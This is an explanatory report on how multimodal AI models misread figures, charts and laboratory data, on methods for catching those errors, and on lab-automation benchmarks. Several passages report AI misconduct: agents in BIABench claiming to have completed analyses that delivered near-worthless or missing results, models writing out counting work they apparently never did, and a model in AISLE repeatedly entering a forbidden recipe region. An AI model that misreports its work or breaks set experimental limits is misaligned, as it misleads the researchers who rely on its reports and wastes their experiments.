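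Suppose 10 of the 100 labels in a scanned figure are unreadable, and a model never flags a readable one. If Gemini 3.1 Pro reads out a label without a warning, the chance that the label was unreadable falls from 10% to 3.1% (2.9 of the 92.9 labels it reads out this way). With GPT-5.2 the chance is still 9.3%, so the user learns almost nothing from the lack of a warning.

How the user asks also matters. Oamen and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 mentioned the unreadable element in 23% of its open descriptions, compared with 8% when they asked about it directly. They suspect that a direct question pushes models towards a definite answer. A good record also doesn't seem to carry over from one model to its successor. Gemini 4 Argon, a later Google model, almost never declined to answer when Han and colleagues removed the images, although a missing image isn't the same as a blurred label.

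In their caption test, Oamen and colleagues rewrote the captions of 100 figures to include two or three false claims each, then asked models to describe the figures. The two best models followed the caption instead of the image on about one false claim in nine. At that rate, if a caption contains three false claims and the model judges each independently, the description has about a 30% chance of including at least one.

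The user's question can mislead a model in the same way. Models scored worst on average on the probes that asked how a result compared with a benchmark line that the chart didn't have. Similarly, "Why did the protein band fade after treatment?" invites the model to accept that the band faded, while "Compare the bands in lanes 2 and 3" leaves that open.

*Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026) tested a remedy in which the model describes the image before receiving the accompanying text, then weighs the two. This worked better than giving the model everything at once for five of six models when Gemini wrote the false texts, but worse for three of four when GPT-4o wrote them. The precaution takes little effort, but the evidence that it helps is mixed.

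### What the written reasoning reveals

A model's written reasoning is faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer. Users who read the reasoning to find errors rely on it being faithful, as did many of the researchers who sorted models' errors by cause.

A model's written reasoning can leave out its error. *Do MLLMs See What We See?* (2026), a study of how models misread charts, separates two cases. In the first, the model writes down a wrong value, such as 40 for a point at 50, which a reader can check against the chart. In the second, it never states the value, and only its later conclusions imply that it misread something.

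A model's reasoning can also describe work the model apparently never did. *HumanSightBench* (2026) examined failures shared by leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Qwen3.8-Max. When counting rings, the models wrote out what looked like a careful count by coordinates, but the totals were wrong and varied between runs. The paper gives single cases and makes no claim about how common they are. *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) reviews wider evidence, citing studies in which models looked at the right part of an image but didn't use it, or gave explanations that didn't hold up when researchers changed the evidence.

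In other cases the reasoning does affect the answer, which creates a different problem. In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) placed one false sentence about the image, such as a wrong colour for an object, at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue with the image still in view. They tested ten open models on 3,000 questions about photographs, charts and printed mathematics problems, and counted only questions that a model answered correctly both without the sentence and with a true one in its place.

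On photographs, the models recovered from the false sentence and gave the right answer only 49.8% of the time. With a neutral sentence in the same place, 94.3% of the answers were right, so most of the harm came from the false claim rather than from adding a sentence. Recovery was better on charts (69.1%) and mathematics (77.6%), probably because a false value there often contradicts other printed numbers. When the researchers supplied the evidence as text instead of a photograph, the models recovered 86% of the time, so they were much better at correcting themselves from text than from an image.

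Even on photographs that a model answered with more than 99% probability on its own, it recovered from the false sentence in only 47.5% of cases. The false sentence did more harm when it began "Looking at the image", which is how models often introduce their own readings. Lyu and colleagues inserted the errors themselves and tested ten open models, each with at most 35 billion parameters. If larger models behave similarly, a long explanation after a misreading is unlikely to correct it.

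### Asking again

Asking a model the same question again exposes many slips in its derivations but not systematic misreadings. *Practice in Text, Act in Pixels* (2026) measured how often misreadings recur when small models read screenshots. On new screenshots, 93.2% of one model's errors fell on elements it had already misread in an earlier set, although these made up 36% of what it read. The same buttons and fields recur across screenshots far more than the same contents recur across scientific figures, so the rate for figures may well be lower.

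Redrawing the figure in another style misses the same errors. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot*, worked out which changes to a figure do expose a systematic error. Suppose a model reads every bar 20% too high and reports 60 for a bar of 50. New colours or fonts won't change that. If the user doubles every value and redraws the chart, the bar becomes 100 and the model reports 120, exactly twice its first answer, so the error stays hidden. If the user instead adds 50 to every value, the model still reports 120 for the bar of 100, but its first answer implies 60 + 50 = 110, and the mismatch reveals the error.

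More generally, suppose the model's answer is αa + β when the true value is a. If the data are multiplied by c, the new answer differs from c times the old answer by β(1 − c). If δ is added to the data, the new answer differs from the old answer plus δ by δ(α − 1). A model can pass both tests only if β = 0 and α = 1, in which case it reads the value correctly.

Khanbayov and Kurban tested this on 900 generated charts with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model. In 97 cases, the model gave a wrong answer that stayed mostly the same when they redrew the chart in eight styles. Changing the data flagged 53.6% of these errors but also 14% of right answers. Asking the same question eight times flagged 23.1% at the same false alarm rate, though they measured this on only 39 of the errors.

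Changing the data works less well as a check when the model mixes up labels. If it always takes bar A for bar B, swapping the two labels doesn't reveal the error, because the model makes the same mistake in both versions. In a set of 150 charts with six categories, swapping labels flagged only 5.3% of label errors, while shifting every label by one place flagged 44.0%.

The method needs the data behind the figure, and a researcher who has that data doesn't need a model to read the figure. But someone about to have a model read 200 published plots could still use the method first, by drawing a few similar plots from known data and seeing how the model misreads them.

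### Asking another model

A second model helps catch errors if it makes different mistakes from the first. *PlotGround* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked 16 models for 1,119 values plotted in biology preprints whose authors had released the underlying data. One bar has the value 4.99 and visibly extends beyond the final grid line, on an axis whose last printed number is 4. Eight models made the same mistake, answering exactly 4, and three answered 5.

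Two models picked at random from the 16 would both answer 4 with probability (8 × 7)/(16 × 15) = 23% and both answer 5 with probability (3 × 2)/(16 × 15) = 2.5%. For this bar, agreement between two models would usually mean that both were wrong. Zhang and colleagues chose the case to illustrate a tendency to report the nearest printed number, so it isn't typical. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model, got 87.5% of all the values right to within 5%, and 73.8% to within 2%.

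A user can also give one model's solution to another and ask it to find the mistake. *MMErroR* tests how well this works on 1,997 flawed solutions to questions with images. GPT-5 wrote the solutions, each containing exactly one error, and experts vetted them. Twelve models had to classify each error as a misread image, misapplied knowledge, a misunderstood question or faulty reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored highest at 66.65%, compared with 23% for random guessing and 76% to 90% for human experts.

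When the models could also answer that there was no error, Gemini fell to 61.39% and Llama 4 Maverick fell from 39.5% to 18.1%. Every solution in the set is flawed, so these scores don't measure how often a model would reject a sound solution.

In a further test on 200 of the questions, Gemini answered 82.5% correctly when given the question and the flawed solution. Telling it which step was wrong raised this to 84.0%, and telling it the type of error raised it to 90.5%. A user who suspects that a model has misread a figure may therefore do better to say so than to point to a step in the solution.

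A second model can also judge whether a figure supports a written conclusion. Lal, Bandham and colleagues (*MuSciClaims*, 2025) took 505 claims from physics, chemistry and biology papers, each supported by a figure. They rewrote each claim so that its figure contradicted it, for instance by changing "suppresses" to "enhances", and paired each original claim with an unrelated figure. This gave 1,515 cases, split equally between supporting, contradicting and unrelated figures.

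The 12 models, from 2024 and 2025, labelled too many claims as supported. GPT-4o correctly labelled 93% of the supported claims but only 23% of the contradicted ones, and 57% of its "supported" verdicts were wrong. OpenAI's o3, one of the two best models, correctly labelled 61% of the contradicted claims, and about a third of its "supported" verdicts were wrong. Most claims in a real paper are probably true, so "supported" verdicts would be wrong less often there. For someone looking for errors, the share of contradicted claims a model misses matters more, and o3 missed 39%.

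### Listing the readings first

Asking a model to list every value, label and connection before it solves the problem helps the user catch misreadings that might otherwise go unnoticed. Comparing that list with the figure is easier than searching a page of algebra for a number that the model took from the wrong curve.

The benefit depends on someone checking the list. If the model goes straight on to solve the problem, any wrong entry becomes part of its written reasoning, and models often stick with false statements in their reasoning. Lyu and colleagues found that prompting models to check themselves also made them abandon true statements. Training on examples of recovering from errors worked better, but users can't do that. It is safer to ask for the readings alone, correct them, and send the corrected list back as text with the question.

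A model can misread part of an image and still answer correctly. Khanbayov and Kurban's earlier paper, *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026), checked the intermediate readings of three small models on charts. At least one reading was wrong in about four fifths of cases, yet 55–62% of those cases still ended in the right answer. For example, a model asked which of two bars is taller can misread both by 10% and still choose the right one. Rejecting every answer with a wrong reading would therefore discard many correct answers, so it makes sense to first check the readings that could change the result.

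The same study found that it was rare for a model to get every reading right and still answer wrongly (4.9–6.6% of cases), but its questions were simple. On hard physics problems, confirming that every reading is right doesn't check the choice of law or the derivation.

### Zooming in and measuring with code

Many current systems can crop and enlarge parts of an image while they work. Enlarging can preserve detail that the image encoder would otherwise lose, as it did with the striped shoe, but the average gain is small. In *ZoomLynx* (2026), a model's accuracy without the enlarged copy of the cropped region was 1.18 points lower overall and 4.37 points lower on the questions where the tool had enlarged something, but both margins of error extend to zero.

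More tools don't necessarily make a model more accurate. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Immediate and Prospective Credit Assignment* (2026) gave small medical models tools for locating, pointing, rotating and measuring in addition to zooming, and their accuracy did not consistently improve. The models with only a zoom tool used it on fewer than half the questions on average, so part of the problem may be that models don't zoom in when they need to.

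Cropping a figure by hand is more dependable than leaving the choice to the model, because a person chooses the right part. In a test on 101 claims, Lal and colleagues found that models judged claims better when they saw only the relevant panel instead of the whole figure. When the models had to pick out the panel themselves, they did no better than with the whole figure, and GPT-4o's F1 score fell from 0.56 to 0.47. The crop has to keep everything needed to interpret the panel. A Western blot cropped without its loading controls is sharper but can no longer show whether the protein level changed.

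Splitting a figure into tiles also helps, up to a limit, when the task is to extract many points. In *Losing Sight of the Image in Long Chart Extraction* (Goel, Das and Takahashi, 2026), tiling raised the share of points that the models found from 48% to 67%. But within each tile, as in whole charts, the points that a model wrote later were less likely to match real ones. Some models copied earlier series or filled empty regions with regular grids of invented points. A program that checks only the format of the output does not catch these errors.

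Code can replace the estimate with a measurement. For the bar of 4.99, suppose the 0 mark is at pixel row 700 and the 4 mark is at row 220, so one unit spans 120 pixels. If the top of the bar is at row 101, its value is (700 − 101)/120 ≈ 4.99. A one-pixel error in locating the top would change the result by less than 0.01. The program calculates the value from pixel positions, so it can't default to the nearest printed number.

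Zhang and colleagues tested this approach on 500 of their questions. They gave Claude Code, a system that lets a model run programs, the text and figures of each paper. Running on Claude Sonnet 5, it cropped and enlarged the panels, measured pixel positions in most cases, and got 90.0% right to within 5%. With the authors' data tables instead of the figures, it got 97.4% right at about a quarter of the cost. Claude Sonnet 5 without tools scored 74.4% on the full set, but that test used lower-resolution images and left out the paper's text, so the tools don't account for the whole difference.

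When a model measures a plot with code, the risk shifts to calibrating the axis. If it reads the axis mark at row 220 as 3 instead of 4, it calculates 599/160 = 3.74, and every value on the plot comes out 25% too low. The results will still look precise and agree with each other. Code can also measure the wrong point, which may be why scatter and volcano plots, with many similar dots, were among the hardest for the 16 models. Users can check for both errors by asking the program to report which axis marks it used and to draw its chosen points on the figure.

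Even a paper's own data tables need some care as a check on a model's reading. Zhang and colleagues found eight figures that disagreed with the data released with them, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reading matched the figure in all eight. *PlotPick* (Carstensen, 2026) presents a tool that has models extract data from many figures at once. The nine models tested scored 79.1–96.0% on 300 charts, and Carstensen still tells users to check every value against its source figure.

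### Units, limiting cases and computer-checked proofs

Checking units takes almost no effort, but it catches only some errors. If a model writes v² = W × m for the block, the units don't match. The units still match if the model drops the ½ from ½mv², because ½ has no units, or if it misreads a distance of 4 m as 5 m.

Checking limiting cases catches more errors. For the ball thrown from the balcony, the time to land should increase with the balcony's height, so an answer that doesn't depend on the height must be wrong. But a wrong formula can have the right limits. For the ball on two ropes, GPT-4o answered cos θ instead of cos²θ. Both equal 1 when the rope hangs straight down and 0 when it is horizontal, so they differ only at angles in between, such as 60°. Catching the error there requires a second way to calculate the right value.

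Some figures contain enough redundancy to expose a misreading in the same way. The angles of a triangle have to add up to 180° and the slices of a pie chart to 100%. If a model reads the two angles between a pair of rays as 10° and 9°, at least one reading is wrong, because they should add up to 360°. Other misreadings, such as that of the wedge in carvone, don't create an inconsistency like this.

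The strictest check on a derivation is a computer-checked proof, written in a language such as Lean. Nobody has to read the steps to trust the result, but people must confirm that the statement being proved is the theorem they meant. This is manageable for a well-known theorem, because mathematicians agree on what it says and its statement is usually much shorter than its proof.

A question about a figure doesn't come with an agreed formal statement, so someone, often the model itself, has to write one from the figure. If the model misreads the force graph, Lean will still confirm that a 2 kg block pushed by a force that falls evenly from 10 N to zero over 5 m reaches 5.0 m/s. That theorem is true, but it describes a different graph. A computer check would eliminate the derivation slips in the opening example but none of the 40 misreadings.

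### Reading the figure again by eye

Having people re-read the figures is the most direct check for misreadings, and its main drawback is the time it takes. Zhang and colleagues had four reviewers check all 1,205 candidate questions with WebPlotDigitizer, software in which a person marks the axes and the point and the program calculates the value. The reviewers flagged 131 questions because their value differed from the reference by more than 2% or the figure was unclear, and a fifth reviewer settled those. The team discarded 86 questions that an automated process, including a model's own reading of each figure, had let through.

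Experts make mistakes too. The weaker group of experts in *MMErroR* misdiagnosed about a quarter of the flawed solutions, even though they knew that each contained an error. A careful student can re-read values off a plot, but judging a chemical mechanism takes a specialist.

A user who can't re-read every value should start with the ones that affect the answer most. For the alloy with 18% of metal B, that means the boundary of the solid, where an error of one percentage point changes the melted fraction by nearly half. It also helps to read the value before looking at the model's, since a person who has just seen "17%" is more likely to read 17% on the axis.

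## What the errors do in research work

In BioBasicsBench, GPT-6 Astra picked the wrong colony from a gel. A researcher who followed that answer would have grown the colony overnight, extracted its DNA and sent it for sequencing, which would have shown that the inserted gene was missing. The mistake would have wasted about three days but gone no further, because this routine check would have caught it.

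A researcher in a hurry might skip the sequencing and put the DNA into cells to see what the gene does. The cells wouldn't change because they never received the gene, but the researcher might conclude that the gene has no effect. Repeating the experiment with the same DNA would give the same result. Only a different kind of test, such as checking whether the cells make the gene's protein, would expose the mistake.

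An error can affect more work when it enters a dataset. Suppose a model reads the same quantity from 200 published plots and a team averages the readings. If each reading is off by about 20% at random, the average is off by about 1.4%. If the model reads every plot 20% too high, the average is also 20% too high. That error carries into anything others calculate from the average, and most people who download the dataset will never look at the plots.

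*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a review of experiments run by AI systems, sorts failures by what they damage. Operational failures change what happens to the sample or how the equipment measures it, epistemic failures direct experiments at the wrong question, and evidential failures leave a conclusion that the record doesn't support. If a system picks the wrong colony and then claims that the gene has no effect, the first error is operational and the second is evidential, and only the second would reach other laboratories.

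### Costs in homework, literature searches and laboratories

Let e be the share of answers that are wrong and d the chance that a later step exposes a wrong one. If R is the cost of redoing the work after discovery and H is the cost when nobody notices, then

expected cost per answer = e × [d × R + (1 − d) × H]

The table applies this to three uses of a model that is wrong 10% of the time. The inputs are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on the exact values.

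| Use | Chance of exposure | Cost if exposed | Cost if unnoticed | Expected cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking homework | 80% | 12 minutes | 1 hour | 2 minutes |
| Taking a value from a published plot | 20% | 30 minutes | 40 hours | 3.2 hours |
| Choosing a sample in a laboratory | 95% | 20 hours | 200 hours | 2.9 hours |

Errors cause about the same expected loss in the literature search as in the laboratory, but for opposite reasons. Few wrong values read from plots are ever discovered. Nearly all wrong samples in the laboratory are discovered, but each one wastes an experiment. Recording which figure each value came from would let others check it. If that raised the chance of discovering a wrong value to 60%, the expected loss from the literature search would halve. In the laboratory, catching errors before the experiment starts would help more.

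A ten-minute check by eye that catches nine errors in ten would save more than two and a half hours per answer in either of those uses, but for homework it would take more time than it could save.

Mathematical solutions are even easier to check, and *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics with biomedicine on this point. A program can verify a candidate solution with very little compute, so a method that generates huge numbers of mostly wrong candidates can still make progress. Biomedical tests are slow and expensive, and each one resolves only part of the question. Suppose 10% of a model's hypotheses are right, and a test comes out positive for 80% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. After one positive result, a hypothesis has only a 47% chance of being right. A second positive result from an independent test raises that to 88%,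 but doubles the cost of testing.

### Running experiments on real equipment

AISLE (AI Scientists' Last Exam) tests models by letting their answers control laboratory equipment. The company 律动造物 started the project with four universities, and 机器之心's *AI Scientists「终极大考」，全球首个真实湿实验的Physical AI Verifier来了* (2026) reports that the paper and code are public. In the first round, with results released in November 2026, seven models proposed experiments, automated laboratories in Sydney and Singapore ran them, and the models used the measurements to choose the next ones. The laboratories ran 4,079 experiments in 46,626 minutes (about 32 days) of instrument time.

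In most optimisation tasks, a model had 12 rounds to reach a target, such as a solution of a given colour. With four ingredients, 3 of 54 runs in Sydney met the strict standard, and 15 runs of the matching task in Singapore succeeded. With eight ingredients, none of the 54 runs succeeded. GPT-5.5 scored 90.74 out of 100 on optimisation in simulation but 16.46 on the real machines. It still had the best overall score, 41.19, among the models that completed the laboratory tests.

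The equipment caused part of that drop. The two laboratories had different success rates on matching tasks, and a noisy measurement can make a good recipe appear to fail. How much of the rest the models caused depends on how well a chemist, or an ordinary optimisation program, would do in the same 12 rounds.

The task closest to reading a figure asked models to estimate an acid's pKa from spectra. The best model passed 12 of 18 runs and the worst passed 2. With so few runs, the best model's true pass rate could be anywhere from about 41% to 87%. DeepTech深科技 reports that some estimates were inaccurate and that some models misjudged how many pKa values to report (an acid that can give up two protons has two).

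A wrong pKa matters because it changes the calculated charged share of an acid, which is 1/(1 + 10^(pKa − pH)). At pH 5, an acid is 76% charged if its pKa is 4.5 and 50% charged if its pKa is 5.0. A chemist who uses the wrong value in a formulation may notice the error when the mixture doesn't behave as expected, but if the value goes into a table of acids, the error may go unnoticed.

In another test, the organisers introduced a hidden pipetting error partway through. Of the 20 runs in which the error took effect, 12 got back to the target. Gemini, which had the highest score for optimising real experiments, recovered in none of its three. Claude retested an old recipe, got a clearly different result and correctly concluded that the system had changed. But it kept combining measurements from before and after the change, and recovered only in the last round. Kimi attributed the same kind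 of inconsistency to noise and never recovered.

Mixing measurements from before and after an instrument changes can do harm. Suppose 60 µL of dye gives the target colour, and then the pipette starts delivering 10% too little, so the right setting becomes 66.7 µL. A model that averages six old measurements with two new ones estimates that the pipette delivers 97.5% of the set volume. It sets 61.5 µL and gets a colour 7.7% too weak. After four more new measurements, the colour is still 5.3% too weak. A model that discarded the old data would find the right setting after the first new measurement.

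Claude's retest, the standard check for drift, worked, but the next step failed. A user who read only the sentence where Claude recognised the change would have been reassured too early.

GLM went wrong in a similar way in one run of a simulated safety task, where its instructions marked some recipes as forbidden. It predicted that a new recipe would avoid the forbidden region and have a colour difference of about 1.02, but the simulation returned about 1.97. In the next round it again predicted a safe result and again broke the rule, which ended the run. No run by any model reached the target without entering the forbidden region.

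AISLE's organisers chose colour and pH chemistry because it is cheap, quick and easy to repeat. A failed round wastes a little dye, but the same errors would waste far more in a week-long synthesis.

### Choosing the next experiment

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tests how AI agents, models that can run programs and open files by themselves, decide what to do after reading a result. It comes from Gamow Labs, a company that produces data on biological experiments, and is unrelated to the older LAB-Bench. Its 20 tasks are built from real records in drug discovery and genomics. In each task, the agent gets everything the laboratory knew at the time and has to commit to the next step. Its answer is then compared with what the laboratory decided, using 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria per task.

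GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. Astra took a median of 5 minutes per task and Opus took 35. These scores cover every kind of criterion. On average, the five agents met 47% of the criteria that required them to identify something, but only 21% of those that required them to choose, commit or rank. None met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

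One task involved Tn5, an enzyme that cuts DNA into pieces for sequencing. The agents compared traces showing the lengths of the pieces under different conditions. All five chose the trace with a peak at 238 base pairs, despite its broad shoulder of pieces more than 1,000 base pairs long, which came from DNA that the enzyme had barely cut. The laboratory chose a trace with a peak at 210 base pairs and no such shoulder. The agents may have read the peak correctly, but they gave it too much weight, much as models did in their attribution errors about molecules. If the laboratory had used the agents' choice, it might not have discovered the problem until after paying for the sequencing.

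A second agent would often not have helped. If the five agents had failed independently, all five would have missed about 59 of the 406 criteria, but they all missed 182. Only about one criterion would have been met by all five, but 31 were. This is partly because some criteria were harder than others. Either way, agreement between two agents is weaker evidence for a user than it looks.

Reilly and colleagues also chose five decisions that every agent had got wrong and added one sentence to each task, pointing to evidence that GPT-6 Astra already had. Astra then got all five right. In one task, a compound strongly activated NF-κB, a protein that switches on genes under stress, and then killed the cells. Four of the five agents designed a test of whether NF-κB caused the deaths, but ranked it second. The added sentence was an instruction to rank first the experiment that could separate a cause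 from a bystander, and with it Astra's score rose from 4 to 15 out of 20.

The researchers take this as evidence that the models have the knowledge and don't use it. That may be right, but the people who wrote the hints knew the answers. Such a hint comes close to giving away the answer to an agent that had already ranked the right test second. The researchers also ran each hinted task only once. The answer key is also limited to what one laboratory did, and another good laboratory might have chosen differently.

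*TwinLab-Bench* (2026) found a related weakness when it tested models in simulated laboratories based mostly on real data. The strongest model averaged below 50 out of 100. Claude Opus 5.5's most common experimental error was accepting a mechanism without a test that could rule out the alternatives. Many further experiments may not reveal this error. If a drug kills cells and activates NF-κB, every repeat will show both effects, whether or not one causes the other. Blocking NF-κB and checking whether the cells still die would test whether its activation causes the deaths.

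An agent can also plan its experiments so that no result arrives in time to change the next one. *SlowLab* (Feng, 2026) gave three low-cost models a year in four simulated greenhouse compartments, where crops take months to grow and a planting can't be undone. The models planted in two synchronised batches, so nothing they measured during the season changed what they planted. On 48 unseen sites, they scored close to a standard grower's settings and clearly below an ordinary optimisation program that started from those settings. Better use of the measurements might not have closed the gap, because reading measurements during the season didn't improve the results of any method in the test.

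### Measurements from raw micrographs

Biologists often need a model to turn images into a table of numbers, and an unnoticed error can spread furthest in this kind of work. *BIABench* (Pan, Panzeri and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds 16 such analyses from published studies. An agent receives the raw microscope images and a biologist's request, such as to track every cell through an 800-frame film of dividing bacteria. The agent chooses its own software, and a program scores its output from 0 to 1 against the published result.

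Six agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did well on routine flat images. The best agents scored between 0.85 and 0.96 on three of the easier tasks, including cell counting, but no agent scored above 0.19 on two tasks with three-dimensional images. Claude Opus 5 scored at most 0.25 on those two. Detailed instructions from an expert barely changed the average score, but they changed the scores on individual tasks a lot. With DeepSeek V4-Flash, they raised the bacterial tracking score from 0.32 to 0.94 and lowered the cell counting score from 0.83 to 0.42.

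The failures differ in how easily a user would notice them. 科技行者's *AI能自己做显微镜图像分析了吗？* (2026) describes three that the researchers examined:

- One agent wrote a textbook-quality script of 211 lines in about three minutes and ended by promising to finish the analysis. It never wrote the table. Anyone who opened the folder would see that.
- Another agent's script reported 1,609 cell nuclei, but its table contained 266. The table put the experimental conditions in the reverse order, which would have turned the study's conclusion upside down. Counting the rows would have exposed it.
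- A third agent put the conditions in the right order but counted about thirty times too few protein spots, because its detection threshold picked up only isolated ones and missed the dense clusters. It never compared the threshold with the images.

The last table would mislead only some users. Someone asking which condition produces the most spots would get the right answer, but someone calculating how much protein each nucleus contains would be wrong by a factor of thirty. People may use a dataset either way, and whoever made the table can't know which use will come next.

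How sound an analysis looked was almost no guide to whether its results were accurate. A second model scored the soundness of each analysis, including its choice of method and its quality checks. These scores had a correlation of 0.29 with the accuracy of the results, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. The correlation fell to 0.09 when the runs that had failed almost completely were left out. An expert cell biologist who reviewed 20 runs did no better at predicting accuracy, and gave scores between 0.74 and 0.82 to five runs whose results were almost worthless.

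The agents' closing messages were also unreliable. In 32 of the 36 runs that delivered files scoring below 0.1, the model said it had completed the task. These counts exclude two agents whose software writes the final summary.

Running the analysis again exposes some of these errors. In 40% of agent-task pairings, three identical runs produced scores more than 0.2 apart. A biologist who saw three different cell counts would know that something was wrong, but not which count to keep. Choosing the longest run would not help, since it was the best in only 20 of the 70 pairings where the scores differed, slightly fewer than chance would give. On the hardest tasks, the agents failed nearly every time, so agreement between runs would not show that the answer was right.

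These scores probably make human analysts look slightly better than they are. Pan and colleagues assume that experts could score close to 1, because each task ends in a result that experts published, but didn't have experts repeat the analyses. Two experts starting from the same raw images might well choose different thresholds.

### Tasks with files attached

*LifeSciBench* (Liu, Ho and colleagues, June 2026) contains 750 tasks written by 173 scientists with experience in the biotechnology or drug industry. GPT-Rosalind scored 45.1% on text-only tasks but 28.1% on those with attached files or web links. GPT-5.5 dropped less, from 29.9% to 21.9%.

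Images probably account for some of that drop, but the second group also includes spreadsheets, long PDFs, DNA sequences, molecular structures and raw instrument files. A model can fail such a task by overlooking a column in a table or writing one wrong letter in a sequence. The two groups also contain different questions, and scientists may attach files mostly to harder ones. To isolate the effect of the images, an experiment would have to set the same tasks twice, once with the image and once with a checked description of it.

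The scoring may also widen the gap. A response passes if it earns at least 70% of the points in a task's marking scheme, so a small loss of points can turn many passes into failures. GPT-Rosalind earned at least half the points on 109 tasks that it passed less than 20% of the time. These partly right answers may be harder to reject than completely wrong ones.

An answer that passes may still be unsafe to act on. In one published example, the model gets measurements from a slice of a cervical tumour and has to recommend the most promising targeted treatments. Of the 76 points available, 22 are for recommending two targets and two drugs that attack them. A response that got everything else right but recommended none of the four would score 54 points, or 71%, and pass.

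### Benefits, improvement and human error

The best-documented successes come from projects that test many of a model's proposals. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, and the model designed recipes for making protein outside living cells. The laboratory tested more than 36,000 recipes over six rounds, and DeepTech深科技 reports that the cost of the protein fell by about 40% compared with the best earlier recipe. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 achieved a 79-fold gain in the efficiency of a method for copying DNA. In a project by Anthropic, Claude generated 318,000 protein designs in 64 hours. Of the 211 tested in the laboratory, 17 bound their target well enough, according to 机器之心.

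That last success rate is 8%, which would be far too low for a homework helper. Here each of the 194 failures used up one test, and none could be mistaken for a success, because the laboratory measured every design it kept. A project like this benefits from its best proposals and can tolerate a poor average. Its weak point is measurement error, because the best of 36,000 noisy results is usually partly lucky. Estimating the size of a gain therefore requires repeated measurements of the winning recipe.

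The models are also improving quickly at reading laboratory data. On BioBasicsBench, GPT-6 Astra scored 23 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol. In AISLE's simulations, it scored 96.53 for optimisation, against 90.74 for GPT-5.5. But it scored only 24.98 for safety, and 机器之心 reports that its score on the constrained experiments fell. So a laboratory can't assume that a model that finds better recipes will also keep to an experiment's limits more reliably.

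Running a model costs little compared with checking its output. In BIABench, the agents using GPT-5.6 Sol took 7 to 32 minutes per analysis and cost $0.38 to $4.75. If a biologist needs an hour to compare the detected cells with the images, the biologist's time accounts for most of the cost. Using the model may still be worthwhile when doing the analysis by hand would take days, but may not be when the biologist has to redo the analysis to check it.

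Whether a model is good enough also depends on how often people get the same task wrong, and the new laboratory benchmarks provide little evidence of that. LabBench counts the laboratory's own decision as correct, and LifeSciBench compares five models only with each other. The best comparison with people comes from ChemExplain's chemistry questions, on which GPT-5.4 slightly outscored the average chemist. By that measure, a researcher who asks GPT-5.4 instead of a random colleague would get answers that are no worse on average.

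But the chemists' mistakes were easier to catch because they usually differed, so a second opinion would have revealed a disagreement. The five agents in LabBench tended to fail on the same criteria, and all five chose the same wrong DNA trace. The two tests are too different for a precise comparison, but a laboratory that replaces two human readers with two models could keep the same error rate and notice fewer of its errors.
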